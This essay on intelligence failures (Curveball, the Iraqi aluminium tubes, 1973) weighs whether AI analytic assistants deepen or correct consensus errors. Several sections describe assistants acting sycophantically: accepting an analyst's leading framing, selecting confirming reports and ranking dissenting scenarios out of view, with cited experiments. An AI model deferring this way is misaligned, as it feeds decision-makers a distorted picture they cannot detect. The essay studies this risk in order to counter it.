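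- A third man reported fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The foreign service that supplied his report never told the Americans who he was.

Repetition also made the evidence seem broader than it was. CIA reports did not always show whether two statements came from the same person, and a president or minister who reads about mobile laboratories week after week can easily take each new item as further confirmation. Allied services also exchanged intelligence without naming their sources, so several governments could repeat one man's story to each other and each believe that the others had confirmed it. A later section calculates how little such repetition adds to the evidence in the case of AI models.

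There were warnings that Curveball might be unreliable. An American officer who met him in May 2000 thought he was badly hungover and noticed that he spoke excellent English, although his handlers had given his lack of English as a reason to refuse meetings. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of his reporting. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that his trucks supposedly took through one site, but analysts suggested that the wall was a temporary structure meant to mislead anyone studying the images.

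In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agency had other sources and could not imagine that Curveball was "it". On 19 December, one of his subordinates argued to a CIA weapons analyst that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to certain places and was not evidence of biological weapons. The analyst won the argument. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case, and his written summary played down the doubts. Nobody had told Secretary of State Colin Powell of those doubts when he presented the mobile laboratories to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. Tenet and his deputy later said that they had not heard them in any detail.

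After the invasion, investigators found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. He had also been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have seen an accident that killed twelve workers. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004. Troops had found two trailers in Iraq that analysts at first took for the laboratories he had described, but the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

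### Estimates built on estimates

The judgement on chemical weapons is an example of what the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called "layering", in which analysts base a new assessment on an earlier one and leave out its uncertainty. Analysts claimed that Iraq had added much of its stockpile in the past year mainly because they had assessed that it was moving chemical munitions between depots in the spring of 2002. They had based that assessment on another, that a certain type of tanker truck in satellite images was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons. After the war, imagery analysts concluded that the movements were probably ordinary maintenance and supply.

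If each of three steps in a hypothetical analysis has a 70 per cent chance of being right when the one before it is right, the chance that all three are right is only about 34 per cent. An analyst who treats the second step as settled will still give the third a 70 per cent chance, and a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell that this figure holds only if the second step is right.

The tanker-truck evidence was also weak because analysts did not know that the number of satellite images taken of suspected weapons sites had more than doubled between 2001 and 2002. They interpreted what may only have been more images as more activity.

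Analysts also lost track of uncertainty when they based a judgement about one weapons programme on a judgement about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's fabricated reports about biological weapons changed their minds, although he had reported nothing about chemical weapons. They reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

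The estimate included some of the missing caution, but too late in the text. It stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before acknowledging, on page 13 of 90, that the drafters knew less about the programme than they had before the Gulf War.

### When finding nothing counted as evidence

The agencies had little direct evidence, which they attributed to Iraq's skill at concealment. They judged in the estimate that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, which implied that the truth was probably worse than they had described. The CIA wrote in a memorandum on the mobile plants that "years of fruitless searches" by inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". When inspectors returned in November 2002 and again found no active programme, many analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience. Analysts treated Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets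 as a "cover story", and they thought human sources who denied that Iraq had the weapons were lying or ignorant.

Concealment can weaken the evidence from a failed search, but it cannot make finding nothing a reason to be more confident that a weapons programme exists. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that Iraq has a programme, and thinks Iraq so good at hiding it that inspectors would find nothing seven times in ten. If they find nothing, the analyst's confidence should fall to about 74 per cent. With perfect concealment, it would stay at 80 per cent.

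The assumption also affected what the agencies collected. Those who recruited agents were told to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, but never whether they existed. One source who denied that Iraq had the weapons said it would never admit to having none because that would be "tantamount to suicide in the Middle East". The Survey Group later concluded, similarly, that Saddam had destroyed the weapons to escape sanctions but obstructed the people who could have confirmed it because he also wanted to look strong to his enemies.

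### Groupthink and political pressure

The Senate committee blamed "group think". It found that the agencies had considered few alternatives and explained away contrary evidence. They had used no red teams or devil's advocates, because nobody saw a need for them.

The WMD Commission put more weight on poor analytic work. It said that analysts had turned a reasonable hypothesis into a presumption and then demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. It also criticised managers. Two analysts in the CIA's weapons centre who pressed for corrections after the war had to leave the centre. Yet in a staff survey of April 2004, 17 per cent of the centre's analysts said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 per cent in the CIA's analytic directorate as a whole. Pressure to conform was therefore common at the agency and cannot by itself explain why this estimate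 went so wrong.

Two British inquiries reached compatible conclusions. Lord Butler's review of July 2004 found no deliberate distortion in the assessments of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces Britain's agreed intelligence judgements, but saw signs of over-reaction to earlier underestimates. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, found that neither the committee nor ministers and their officials had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons.

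Accounts differ more on political pressure. The Senate committee found no evidence that it had caused the exaggerations. The WMD Commission agreed, reporting that every analyst it questioned denied changing a judgement for political reasons, but it accepted that the approach of war had influenced the work. Because troops would soon face whatever Iraq had, analysts leaned towards the worst case without telling readers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the sharp change between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Rovner (2012), a scholar of relations between intelligence and policy, holds that policy pressure did distort the estimates.

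Analysts' denials that pressure influenced them are weak evidence, since people often don't notice what has influenced them and have reasons not to admit it. The dates are more informative. Curveball's reports had raised the biological weapons estimate in 2000, under the previous president, and the CIA had adopted its view of the tubes in 2001, so pressure during 2002 cannot have created either belief. It could still have made analysts state those beliefs more firmly and be less willing to reconsider them, as the Energy analyst's admission suggests.

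The commission had no authority to investigate how politicians used the estimate. The Senate committee examined this later and concluded in June 2008 that several of the administration's specific claims about Iraqi weapons had gone beyond the intelligence available at the time, according to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

### Jervis's objection

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought that the inquiries had explained the failure badly. He made his case in an article, *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), and revised it for his book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2011), which argues that the central inference was plausible. Saddam had built such weapons, used them, lied about them and obstructed inspectors at great cost to his country, and the simplest explanation was that he still had something to hide. Jervis thinks better analysis would have made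 the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. Like Jack Davis, he doubts the groupthink explanation, since the analysts were spread across many agencies. He also doubts that political pressure was the main cause, since the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war mostly believed that Iraq had the weapons too.

The commission conceded much of this. It called the starting hypothesis reasonable and thought that more imaginative analysts would probably not have guessed the truth either. The real disagreement is about how much a careful analyst could have corrected with the evidence available in 2002, and the answer depends on the weapon. Jervis is persuasive on chemical weapons, because Iraq had never properly accounted for its old stocks and "probably has some" was a fair guess. Analysts could more easily have corrected the error about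 the tubes, because the tubes' dimensions, their alloy and the design of the Nasser 81 were all on record. Without the tubes, the CIA and DIA would not have concluded that the nuclear programme had restarted. On biological weapons, the official who called the December meeting about Curveball said that without Curveball the agency had one other human source, "but not much more". In October 2002, analysts could have defended the judgement that Iraq had probably kept some chemical and perhaps biological weapons, and that there was no good evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

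### The failures of 1973 and 2002 compared

The American analysts who described nonexistent Iraqi weapons in 2002 reasoned much as Israeli analysts had in 1973, when they missed a coming attack. Both groups began with a hypothesis that past events supported, and both had a ready explanation for contrary evidence. The Israelis believed the troops were on an exercise, and the Americans believed Iraq was hiding something. Some people in both services saw the problem, but Lieutenant Siman-Tov's memoranda never reached Israeli headquarters, and the doubts about Curveball never reached Powell. The dissent on the tubes did reach readers, but they had to work out for themselves that the dissenting agencies included the one that knew most about centrifuges. INR, which had given the better forecast in May 1973 and then abandoned it, was in the minority again in 2002 and this time kept to its position.

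After underestimating Iraq's weapons in 1991, American analysts decided to take threats more seriously, which is also the obvious lesson of 1973. This made them worse judges of Iraq in 2002. A service that requires less evidence before raising an alarm will miss fewer real threats but report more imaginary ones. Its judgement improves only if it also gets better at telling the two apart.

The WMD Commission recognized this difficulty when it recommended permanent groups to argue against accepted views. It wanted them to take contrarian positions and "not just ones that take a harder line", which it saw as a fault of the Team B exercise of the 1970s. In that exercise, outside critics of the CIA's work on the Soviet Union argued that the threat was greater than the agency believed. A dissenter who always argued for the more dangerous reading would have been valuable in Tel Aviv on 5 October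 1973, but would have agreed with most of the draft in Washington in September 2002.

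## The view that assistants will reinforce the prevailing hypothesis

Israeli and American analysts held on to their wrong hypotheses in 1973 and 2002 without any help from language models. On one view of analytic assistants, such help would have made both errors harder to correct. Three writers supply most of the argument. Debora Pfaff does research at the US National Intelligence University, Jonathan Kwik studies the law of military AI at the Asser Institute, and V. Srivatsan is a retired commander of the Indian Navy. None of them states the whole argument, but their claims fit together like this:

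1. Analysts bring their office's hypothesis to the assistant, in the wording of their questions and in the earlier papers they give it.
2. The assistant's searches, rankings and summaries lean towards that hypothesis, because training rewarded agreement, or towards the most common reading of events, because the training data mostly contain it.
3. Assistants in other offices and agencies lean the same way, so comparing their results does not expose the error.
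4. Analysts who are short of time accept most of the output without going back to the original reports.
5. They treat the output as new support for the hypothesis and file it where the next analyst, and the next assistant, will find it.

If all five hold, a wrong hypothesis gains apparent support without any new evidence, and a consensus error lasts longer. The argument applies even to assistants that are good at their work, because an assistant that improves nine papers in ten could still do serious harm if the tenth is about a question that every agency has wrong.

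Chinese officers have the same worry. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that an article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned that agreeable models could enclose users in "information cocoons" and validate choices they had already made. The article listed intelligence assessment among the uses at risk. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026) favours building an AI sceptic but accepts that people and models could reinforce each other's biases.

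### Influence before any conclusion

Pfaff made her case in the June 2026 issue of Studies in Intelligence, the CIA's journal. She argues that earlier technology mostly changed what went into analysis. Sensors and computers gave analysts more to read, but people still argued over the evidence and wrote the judgement. Generative AI can propose hypotheses and construct a narrative, so it takes part in the reasoning. Pfaff relies on Edwin Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition, in which thinking happens across people, tools and documents as well as inside individual heads. Colleagues influence one another largely by settling what the problem is and which options deserve discussion. An assistant can do this too, and analysts may consult it many times while writing one paper.

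She thinks analysts may give too much weight to a model's assessments because they sound authoritative. Junior analysts may also have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them to think. Assistants may draw analysts towards mainstream interpretations, which conflicts with the standards that require dissent and alternatives. She expects analysts with heavy workloads to approve or reject a model's account of the evidence instead of making sense of it themselves.

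*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) applies a similar argument to the Concept of 1973. If an assistant used an equally mistaken frame to choose and rank the reports for a morning brief, the analyst could not tell this from the brief, however tidy and well sourced it was.

Pfaff makes five recommendations. Agencies should require analysts to mark what the AI contributed and describe the prompts they used. They should strengthen the rules that call for dissent, devil's advocacy and structured analytic techniques, to keep human thinking central. They should use several models together with human judgement, to avoid everyone converging on one answer. They should train analysts to recognise invented facts, bias and overconfidence in AI output. And they should keep audit logs, validate outputs and hold reviews after mistakes, to find out when a judgement derived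 from AI misled them.

The record of prompts may be the most useful of these, because it would show a later inquiry whether the analyst had asked a leading question. Using several models is less certain to help, because if the analyst asks them all the same leading question and they all defer, their agreement only reflects the analyst's view.

Her article is a short research note that predicts a pull towards the mainstream but reports no experiment. The harm would also depend on the office. In 1973 the prevailing hypothesis in Tel Aviv was close to conventional opinion in Washington, so a mainstream assistant would have supported it. In an office with an eccentric theory, the same assistant might help correct it. Pfaff also holds that AI cannot think, but the argument does not need that claim, since a more capable assistant that deferred to the prevailing hypothesis would defend it more persuasively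 even when it was wrong.

### Agreement and overtrust

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) covers assistants for targeting and other military planning. A summary by Kwik's institute, the Asser Institute (*Digital yes-men*, 2025), gives the example of an assistant that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just taken shelter there. The institute attributes assistants' tendency to agree with users to ratings that reward agreement and to the human language that models learn from, which tends to be affirming.

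Kwik expects sycophancy to worsen existing cognitive biases in the short term, because an officer who already leans towards one answer hears it again from what seems to be a separate source. In the long term, Kwik expects it to lead the organisation to trust the system too much. Kwik presents this as theory, but related experiments make it plausible. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites studies in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased than other models and rated their answers as better. An agency that chose its assistant by asking analysts which one they liked might therefore choose the most sycophantic.

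He proposes that developers train models on text that challenges mistaken assumptions and penalise wrong answers that agree with the user. He also proposes that officers learn about the risk and avoid wording known to trigger agreement. He thinks user training has to accompany the technical work because developers can never remove sycophancy completely at the design stage, and he wants procedures that limit the damage when it appears.

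Developers can penalise an assistant for wrongly agreeing with a user only where somebody knows the right answer, and nobody knew the answer to intelligence questions such as whether Sadat would attack. Training users also has limits. Wavell Room (2025), a British defence journal, warns that a leading question will get a confirming answer, but analysts may not recognise their own questions as leading. Batista and Griffiths describe research which found that people unknowingly choose internet search terms that fit their hypothesis. The request "compare this exercise with last year's" would have sounded neutral to an Israeli analyst in September 1973, although it assumes that the Egyptian activity was an exercise.

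### Scenarios ranked out of sight

Srivatsan (2026), in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, worries less about the scenarios that models fail to generate than about what happens to the ones they produce. He describes a loop with five stages. First, planners build assumptions into a system, for instance that an adversary will behave as it has before. Second, the system learns from historical data that reflect the same assumptions, and so appears to confirm them. Third, it still generates unlikely scenarios, but gives them low confidence scores and puts them in annexes or leaves them out of briefings. Fourth, commanders in a hurry accept whatever matches doctrine, because they only have to justify departures from it. In the last stage, which he calls "attention-gating", a ranking by confidence, relevance and fit with the user's intent determines what decision-makers see.

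This mechanism could operate even if every probability were correct. Suppose a system gives a surprise attack a 10 per cent chance and ranks it below six more probable outcomes. The ranking may be correct, but a commander who reads only the first three items will not see the attack, which could destroy the army. Under the American analytic standards, analysts should offer alternatives above all when an improbable event would do great harm, but a list sorted by probability puts such events at the bottom.

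Srivatsan claims that the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, validates his hypothesis, and he offers four incidents:

- American targeting systems treated a primary school in Minab as a military site on the basis of imagery that was years out of date.
- AI systems suggested about 42 targets an hour at US Central Command, too many for people to review properly.
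- Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz and attacked energy facilities in the Gulf, which the AI had rated improbable because Iran had not done so before.
- Planning tools favoured "contained escalation", tagged the alternatives as low confidence and relegated them to annexes.

He supports these with news reports and commentary. He cites no ranking, scenario or annex that any of the systems produced, even though the last two incidents depend on what those outputs contained.

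Other accounts of the war fit Srivatsan's reading poorly. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used its Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, which is a different task from forecasting what Iran would do. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, American forces worked from a long-standing list and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about 42 an hour, so Srivatsan's figure may be a count of strikes rather than of AI suggestions.

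According to Ynetnews, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, warned President Trump before the war that Iran would probably move to close the Strait of Hormuz. Both *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, and Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* conclude from press reports that officials gave such warnings and political leaders discounted them. These accounts rely partly on leaks from officials with reputations to protect, but they still cast strong doubt on the claim that an algorithm kept the scenario from decision-makers.

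The Minab strike is the incident most relevant to analysts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officers ignored them for "expediency". If so, the software flagged the need to check and people overrode it, which undermines Srivatsan's account of how the error arose but supports the premise that people in a hurry do not check.

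His mechanism is therefore plausible, but no case of it has been documented. Some of his remedies are worth adopting anyway. Under one, commanders would state in advance which observations would prove their plan's assumptions wrong. Under another, an officer outside the normal chain of command would certify that someone had considered the dissenting annex.

### How small accommodations add up

Batista and Griffiths explain why a series of slanted summaries can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly, though a single one might do little harm. Suppose someone has seen some evidence, d₀, and settled on a hypothesis, h\*. An unbiased source would draw the next item, d₁, from the process actually at work, whereas a sycophantic source supplies an item that would be typical if h\* were true. The person, unaware of this, applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the earlier probability of each hypothesis,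 p(h | d₀), by the probability of the new item under it, p(d₁ | h). Averaged over many such people, belief is the same after the exchange as before, so the group has learned nothing. But each individual who keeps receiving items that fit h\* grows more certain of it.

An experiment tested this on 557 people using a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to guess the rule behind it, with a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplying another sequence after each guess. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but a natural guess is narrower, such as "increases by two". When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. Only 5.9 per cent did with the default chatbot, about as few as the 8.4 per cent with a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. The default chatbot also inflated confidence about as much as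 an openly sycophantic one. When the sequences were chosen to contradict the guess, 14.1 per cent found the rule, which suggests that a fair sample of evidence helps more than deliberate contradiction.

The puzzle took about five minutes, and the chatbot made up its examples. An analyst's assistant mostly selects from real reports, but selection can mislead in the same way if the analyst assumes the selected reports are a fair sample.

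Suppose an analyst has a modern assistant and some of the reports that reached Israel by 5 October 1973, and starts with a 10 per cent chance of war (the numbers here are invented). Three facts are more likely before a war than in an exercise: the scale of the deployment (twice as likely), the order letting soldiers break the Ramadan fast (three times) and the evacuation of Soviet families (five times). If the facts are independent, they multiply the odds of war by 30, from 1:9 to 30:9, which raises the chance of war to 77 per cent.

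The assistant first accommodates the analyst by accepting how the question is framed. The analyst asks how this autumn's exercise compares with earlier ones, and the assistant begins with the similarities and describes the size of the deployment as growth in the annual exercise. The deployment no longer counts as a sign of war, which leaves the chance at 63 per cent.

The next step is selection, in which the assistant searches for reports relevant to an exercise. A collector filed the order about the fast under morale and religion, so it ranks too low to appear, and the analyst never reads it even though nobody has hidden it. The estimated chance of war is now 36 per cent.

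When the analyst asks what the evacuation means, the assistant suggests that a quarrel between Moscow and Damascus may be the reason. The suggestion is reasonable, but the analyst has just read two pages about an exercise and finds it more convincing than is warranted. The evacuation now seems only twice as likely before a war as otherwise, and the analyst's estimate of the chance of war falls to 18 per cent. Any one of these changes alone would have left the estimate above 50 per cent.

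In the draft, the 18 per cent chance of war becomes "very unlikely". The assistant shortens the paragraph on the evacuation because the paper has already explained it. Two other offices review the draft with assistants that have read it, and both concur. If the analyst treats each concurrence as independent evidence that halves the odds, the estimated chance of war drops to about 5 per cent, although no new report has arrived. The finished paper goes into the files, and the next morning's search retrieves it as background.

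### What would count against the view

The argument depends on three empirical claims, which later sections test: that models defer, that they err alike and that analysts do not check.

There is some evidence that assistants defer to their users. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in Science that found sycophancy in all 11 leading systems it tested. For intelligence analysis, though, flattering language matters less than whether the assistant changes its conclusion to suit the analyst. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) defines integrity as requiring that evidence alone determine a conclusion, so a conclusion that shifts with the framing fails. A wrong answer alone is weak evidence of deference, because the model may lack the ability to find the right one. It would count against the claim if assistants gave the same probability of war and the same contrary evidence to an analyst who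 expected war and to one who expected an exercise, when both supplied the same reports.

The experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) complicates this view. The model was measurably sycophantic, but on average its advice made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer and brought their choices closer together. These results give little support to the idea that assistants create personal echo chambers. They are less reassuring for an intelligence service, because the advice also made people more confident, and analysts could converge on a wrong answer.

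The claim that models make the same errors would be wrong if assistants from different developers, given the same evidence, were wrong together no more often than chance would predict. A fair test has to include leading questions as well as neutral ones, because models that answer neutral questions differently might still agree on a hypothesis the user suggests.

Whether analysts check the assistant's output is the least certain of the three. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point cadets with the general public, notes that little behavioural research has examined automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on automated output) in military settings. It also describes the opposite tendency, to distrust a system too soon, and analysts who did that would be hard to mislead. The claim would fail if an experimenter removed a diagnostic report from the assistant's summary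 and working analysts, under normal deadlines, regularly found the report and changed their judgement because of it.

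## The view that assistants can supply structured dissent

The opposing view is that an assistant's readiness to agree is a design choice that an agency can reverse. If training and instructions can make a model support the hypothesis it is given, other instructions can make it look for faults in that hypothesis. In April 2026, Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, retired officers at the US Army Command and General Staff College, proposed a "Chief Skeptic" assistant in Small Wars Journal. It would be a red-team assistant, which looks for flaws in an assessment and argues for alternatives.

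Woolley and McConnell's sceptic would make users compare rival explanations through analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which scores each item of evidence against several hypotheses and favours the one with the least evidence against it. It would also serve as a "calibration governor", rejecting phrases such as "we feel strongly" and demanding a probability. They think that if someone had asked for the calculated chance of catastrophic failure before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, the decision to launch would have been almost indefensible. This assumes that someone could have calculated a trustworthy figure. People who have to give a number may make one up, though even a made-up number is easier to challenge than a feeling.

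### What an assistant could do that colleagues do not

The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) reported that several government analysts said they were under pressure to say nothing publicly about Iraq's aluminium tubes. An assistant has no career that anyone can threaten, but a manager can still rewrite its instructions or stop using it, so its independence depends on who controls it.

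Arguing an assigned position is also less of a problem for an assistant than for a person. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people assigned to play devil's advocate struggled to argue for things they did not believe, and suggests AI agents as a substitute. An artificial dissenter might also encourage people to dissent. In an interview for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said of the model's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another junior participant doubted that the extra effort was worthwhile if the group made the same decision anyway.

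The clearest advantage of assistants is how fast they read. After the invasion of Iraq, the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence spent a year comparing the agencies' claims with the reports behind them. They made almost 100 requests for further information and received more than 30,000 pages in response. No office could do such a review before publishing an estimate in three weeks, but a language model can read that many pages in a small fraction of the time.

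The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can* (2023) considers how modern tools would have changed prewar analysis of Iraq. It expects AI to keep old and restricted reports in view when analysts change jobs or lose access to them. It also calls for tools that record how analysts weigh each argument and change their thinking, which would make it easier to notice the "layering" of one assessment on another that the Senate committee criticised. It suggests that image-recognition models, trained on millions of pictures, might have identified the vehicles that analysts took for mobile laboratories.

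They concede that AI "cannot yet do deliberative thinking", a claim that dates from the early months of ChatGPT and is now outdated. They also concede that it cannot ensure that analysts ask the right question, which is still an important limit. In their view, the 2002 estimate addressed what evidence there was that Iraq had the weapons, when a better question was how confident the agencies were that it had them. An assistant can suggest other questions if told to, but an analyst who is sure of the question has little reason to ask for others.

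### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is the best-known structured analytic technique, a type of written procedure meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. Heuer (1999) gives the procedure in a chapter of the same name in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for the CIA's analysts between 1978 and 1986.

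Heuer's target is a common shortcut. Analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. Most of that evidence usually fits other answers too, so it is not diagnostic. ACH has eight steps:

1. List the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues of different backgrounds, before anyone judges which are likely.
2. List the significant evidence, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but is not.
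3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that does not discriminate between them. Keep a separate list of what was removed.
5. Work down each column and try to reject the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is usually the most likely, however much evidence the others have in their favour.
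6. Test how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if those items were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, including those that lost.
8. Name future events that would show that the judgement is going wrong.

Heuer thinks analysts are most likely to misunderstand the third step, because it requires them to compare one piece of evidence with every hypothesis before moving on to the next piece. Few people can keep even three to five hypotheses in mind while doing this, so the method uses a matrix. A matrix of five hypotheses and forty items of evidence has 200 cells. Filling them at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours, so a tool that produced a first draft would save most of a working day.

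The analyst still has to make the decision after filling in the matrix. Heuer warns that counting the marks against each hypothesis gives only a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than the rest, and that no procedure guarantees the right answer. But ACH does leave a record of how the analyst reached a judgement, so a critic can point to the exact cell they dispute.

*SATs for LLM Agentic Systems*, a practitioner's guide, describes a version that Scott Roberts built for language models. The model first proposes distinct hypotheses, which it is told not to evaluate. In response to further requests, it lists the evidence that would support or contradict each hypothesis, and then gives a score from −5 to +5. A person reviews the result and adds evidence. The requests are separate because, in a single prompt, the first hypothesis the model produces tends to dominate the evaluation.

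That precaution is sensible, but the design departs from Heuer's in two ways. It evaluates one hypothesis at a time, so the model doesn't have to check whether the same fact fits rival hypotheses equally well. It also gives credit for confirming evidence, which Heuer considered far less significant than evidence against a hypothesis. An agency could therefore buy a tool labelled "ACH" that omits most of what makes the technique useful. According to the guide, nobody has formally measured how much such prompts reduce bias.

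There is better evidence that models can propose rival explanations. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 988 cases from research papers, company filings, accident reports and similar documents by removing the conclusions. Fifteen models proposed hypotheses from the remaining facts. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and human experts who judged 1,500 of the pairs ranked the models in nearly the same order. Overall, the three best models beat the hypotheses taken from the original expert-written documents. In accident investigation, where the evidence is fragmentary, as in intelligence work, only one model did.

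Zhong and colleagues also let the models choose from twelve structured techniques, including ACH. The changes in the models' ratings ranged from a gain of 88 points to a loss of nearly 60, while more than 360 points separated the best model from the worst. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models without the techniques, lost the most. One problem was that models sometimes discarded hypotheses as they worked through the steps. The judges rated how well grounded and useful the hypotheses were, not whether they were true, so the experiment is better evidence for using models to add explanations to a list than for letting them choose from it.

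### The aluminium tubes in a matrix

The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, described earlier, is a good test of ACH because much of the evidence was technical and on record. The numbers below are illustrative.

Heuer allows analysts to replace the marks in the matrix with probabilities, by asking how likely they would be to see each item of evidence if a given hypothesis were true. With two hypotheses, only the ratio of these probabilities matters. Here, that is the probability of the evidence if the tubes were for centrifuges, divided by its probability if they were for rockets. An item with a ratio of 1 does not favor either hypothesis.

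| Evidence | If for centrifuges | If for rockets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq hid the purchase | Expected | Expected | 1 |
| The alloy was 7075-T6 | Plausible | Plausible | 1 |
| The dimensions matched Iraq's existing rocket tubes | Surprising | Expected | 0.1 |

The CIA regarded the secrecy as a sign of a nuclear purpose. But the Department of Energy had pointed out in April 2001 that United Nations sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose. Iraq therefore had as much reason to hide the purchase if the tubes were for rockets as if they were for centrifuges. The alloy was also suitable for both uses. Heuer's fourth step would remove the secrecy and the alloy from the matrix, because neither helps an analyst choose between the two explanations.

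The remaining evidence is the tubes' dimensions. Iraq wanted tubes 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick, and it had declared rocket tubes of exactly that size. A rocket maker would naturally order them, while a centrifuge designer would have little reason to choose such a narrow tube with such thick walls. In the matrix, the match is therefore ten times more likely if the tubes were for rockets than if they were for centrifuges.

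Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of centrifuges, or 80 per cent, because Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme before. Multiplying by the ratios gives odds of 4 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4 to 1. The probability is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29 per cent, which the analyst would call "unlikely" under the present American standards.

Heuer's sixth step is to change the inputs one at a time:

| Change | Odds for centrifuges | Probability |
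|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| Starting odds of 9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |
| Secrecy three times likelier for centrifuges | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| Dimensions only twice as likely for rockets | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Dimensions left out | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The answer depends most on the dimensions. Even an analyst who starts at 90 per cent ends below 50 per cent if the ratio of 0.1 is right, but one who starts at 80 per cent and never learns of the match stays there.

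The ratio depends on how likely the analyst thinks deception is. The CIA called the rocket explanation a "cover story", and a centrifuge programme using rockets as cover might well have copied a rocket's dimensions. If an undisguised centrifuge programme would almost never have chosen those dimensions, a ratio of 0.1 means assuming that one centrifuge programme in ten would have used this disguise. If half would have used it, the ratio rises to 0.5 and the probability to 67 per cent.

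Disguised centrifuges should therefore have their own column. The disguise would have made the centrifuges much less efficient without making the import legal, so one in ten seems more reasonable than one in two. An analyst could dispute that figure but would have to give a reason. The CIA used the cover story to dismiss the match without estimating how likely such a disguise was.

### The work of a red-team assistant

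A red-team assistant would start by checking the key assumptions. It would list what must be true for the assessment to hold, what would make each assumption false, and which assumptions would change the conclusion if they failed. In Israel in 1973, such a list should have included the Concept's assumption about Egyptian air power. Long assessments are harder to check. *SATs for LLM Agentic Systems* warns that a tool that splits a document into pieces can miss assumptions that become visible only when someone compares the parts.

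The assistant would also trace each claim to its original source, however often it had been repeated. *Technical Difficulties* (Levi 2004) lists errors about the Iraqi tubes that this could have exposed. In 2001 the CIA wrote that the tubes' dimensions matched those of the Zippe centrifuge, and the DIA wrote that this design had walls 2.8 millimetres thick, close to the thickness of the tubes. The walls of Zippe's centrifuge were about 1 millimetre thick. The CIA maintained that his published description could also mean 2.8, so in a case like this an assistant should retrieve the passage and let a centrifuge expert interpret it.

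In the estimate, the majority compared the tubes' diameter with Zippe's design but their length and thickness with the Beams design. Levi likens this to identifying a creature as human because it weighs as much as a child and is as tall as an adult. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center compared the tubes with two American rockets, the Mark-40 and Mark-66, and overlooked the Iraqi rocket that used identical tubes. The estimate's claim that Saddam took a personal interest in the purchase came from a single report from a foreign government's service, which did not explain his interest.

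Tracing works only if each report carries a reliable record of where it came from. In a 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, practitioners recommend labeling each item with its source, the step by which the system found it, and every decision an analyst made about it. With such labels, analysts would have seen that almost 100 reports came from one man, Curveball. The practitioners also warn that a model's explanation of its own reasoning is not a faithful record of how it reached a conclusion. The record should therefore consist of documents that a person can open, not the assistant's account of why it relied on them.

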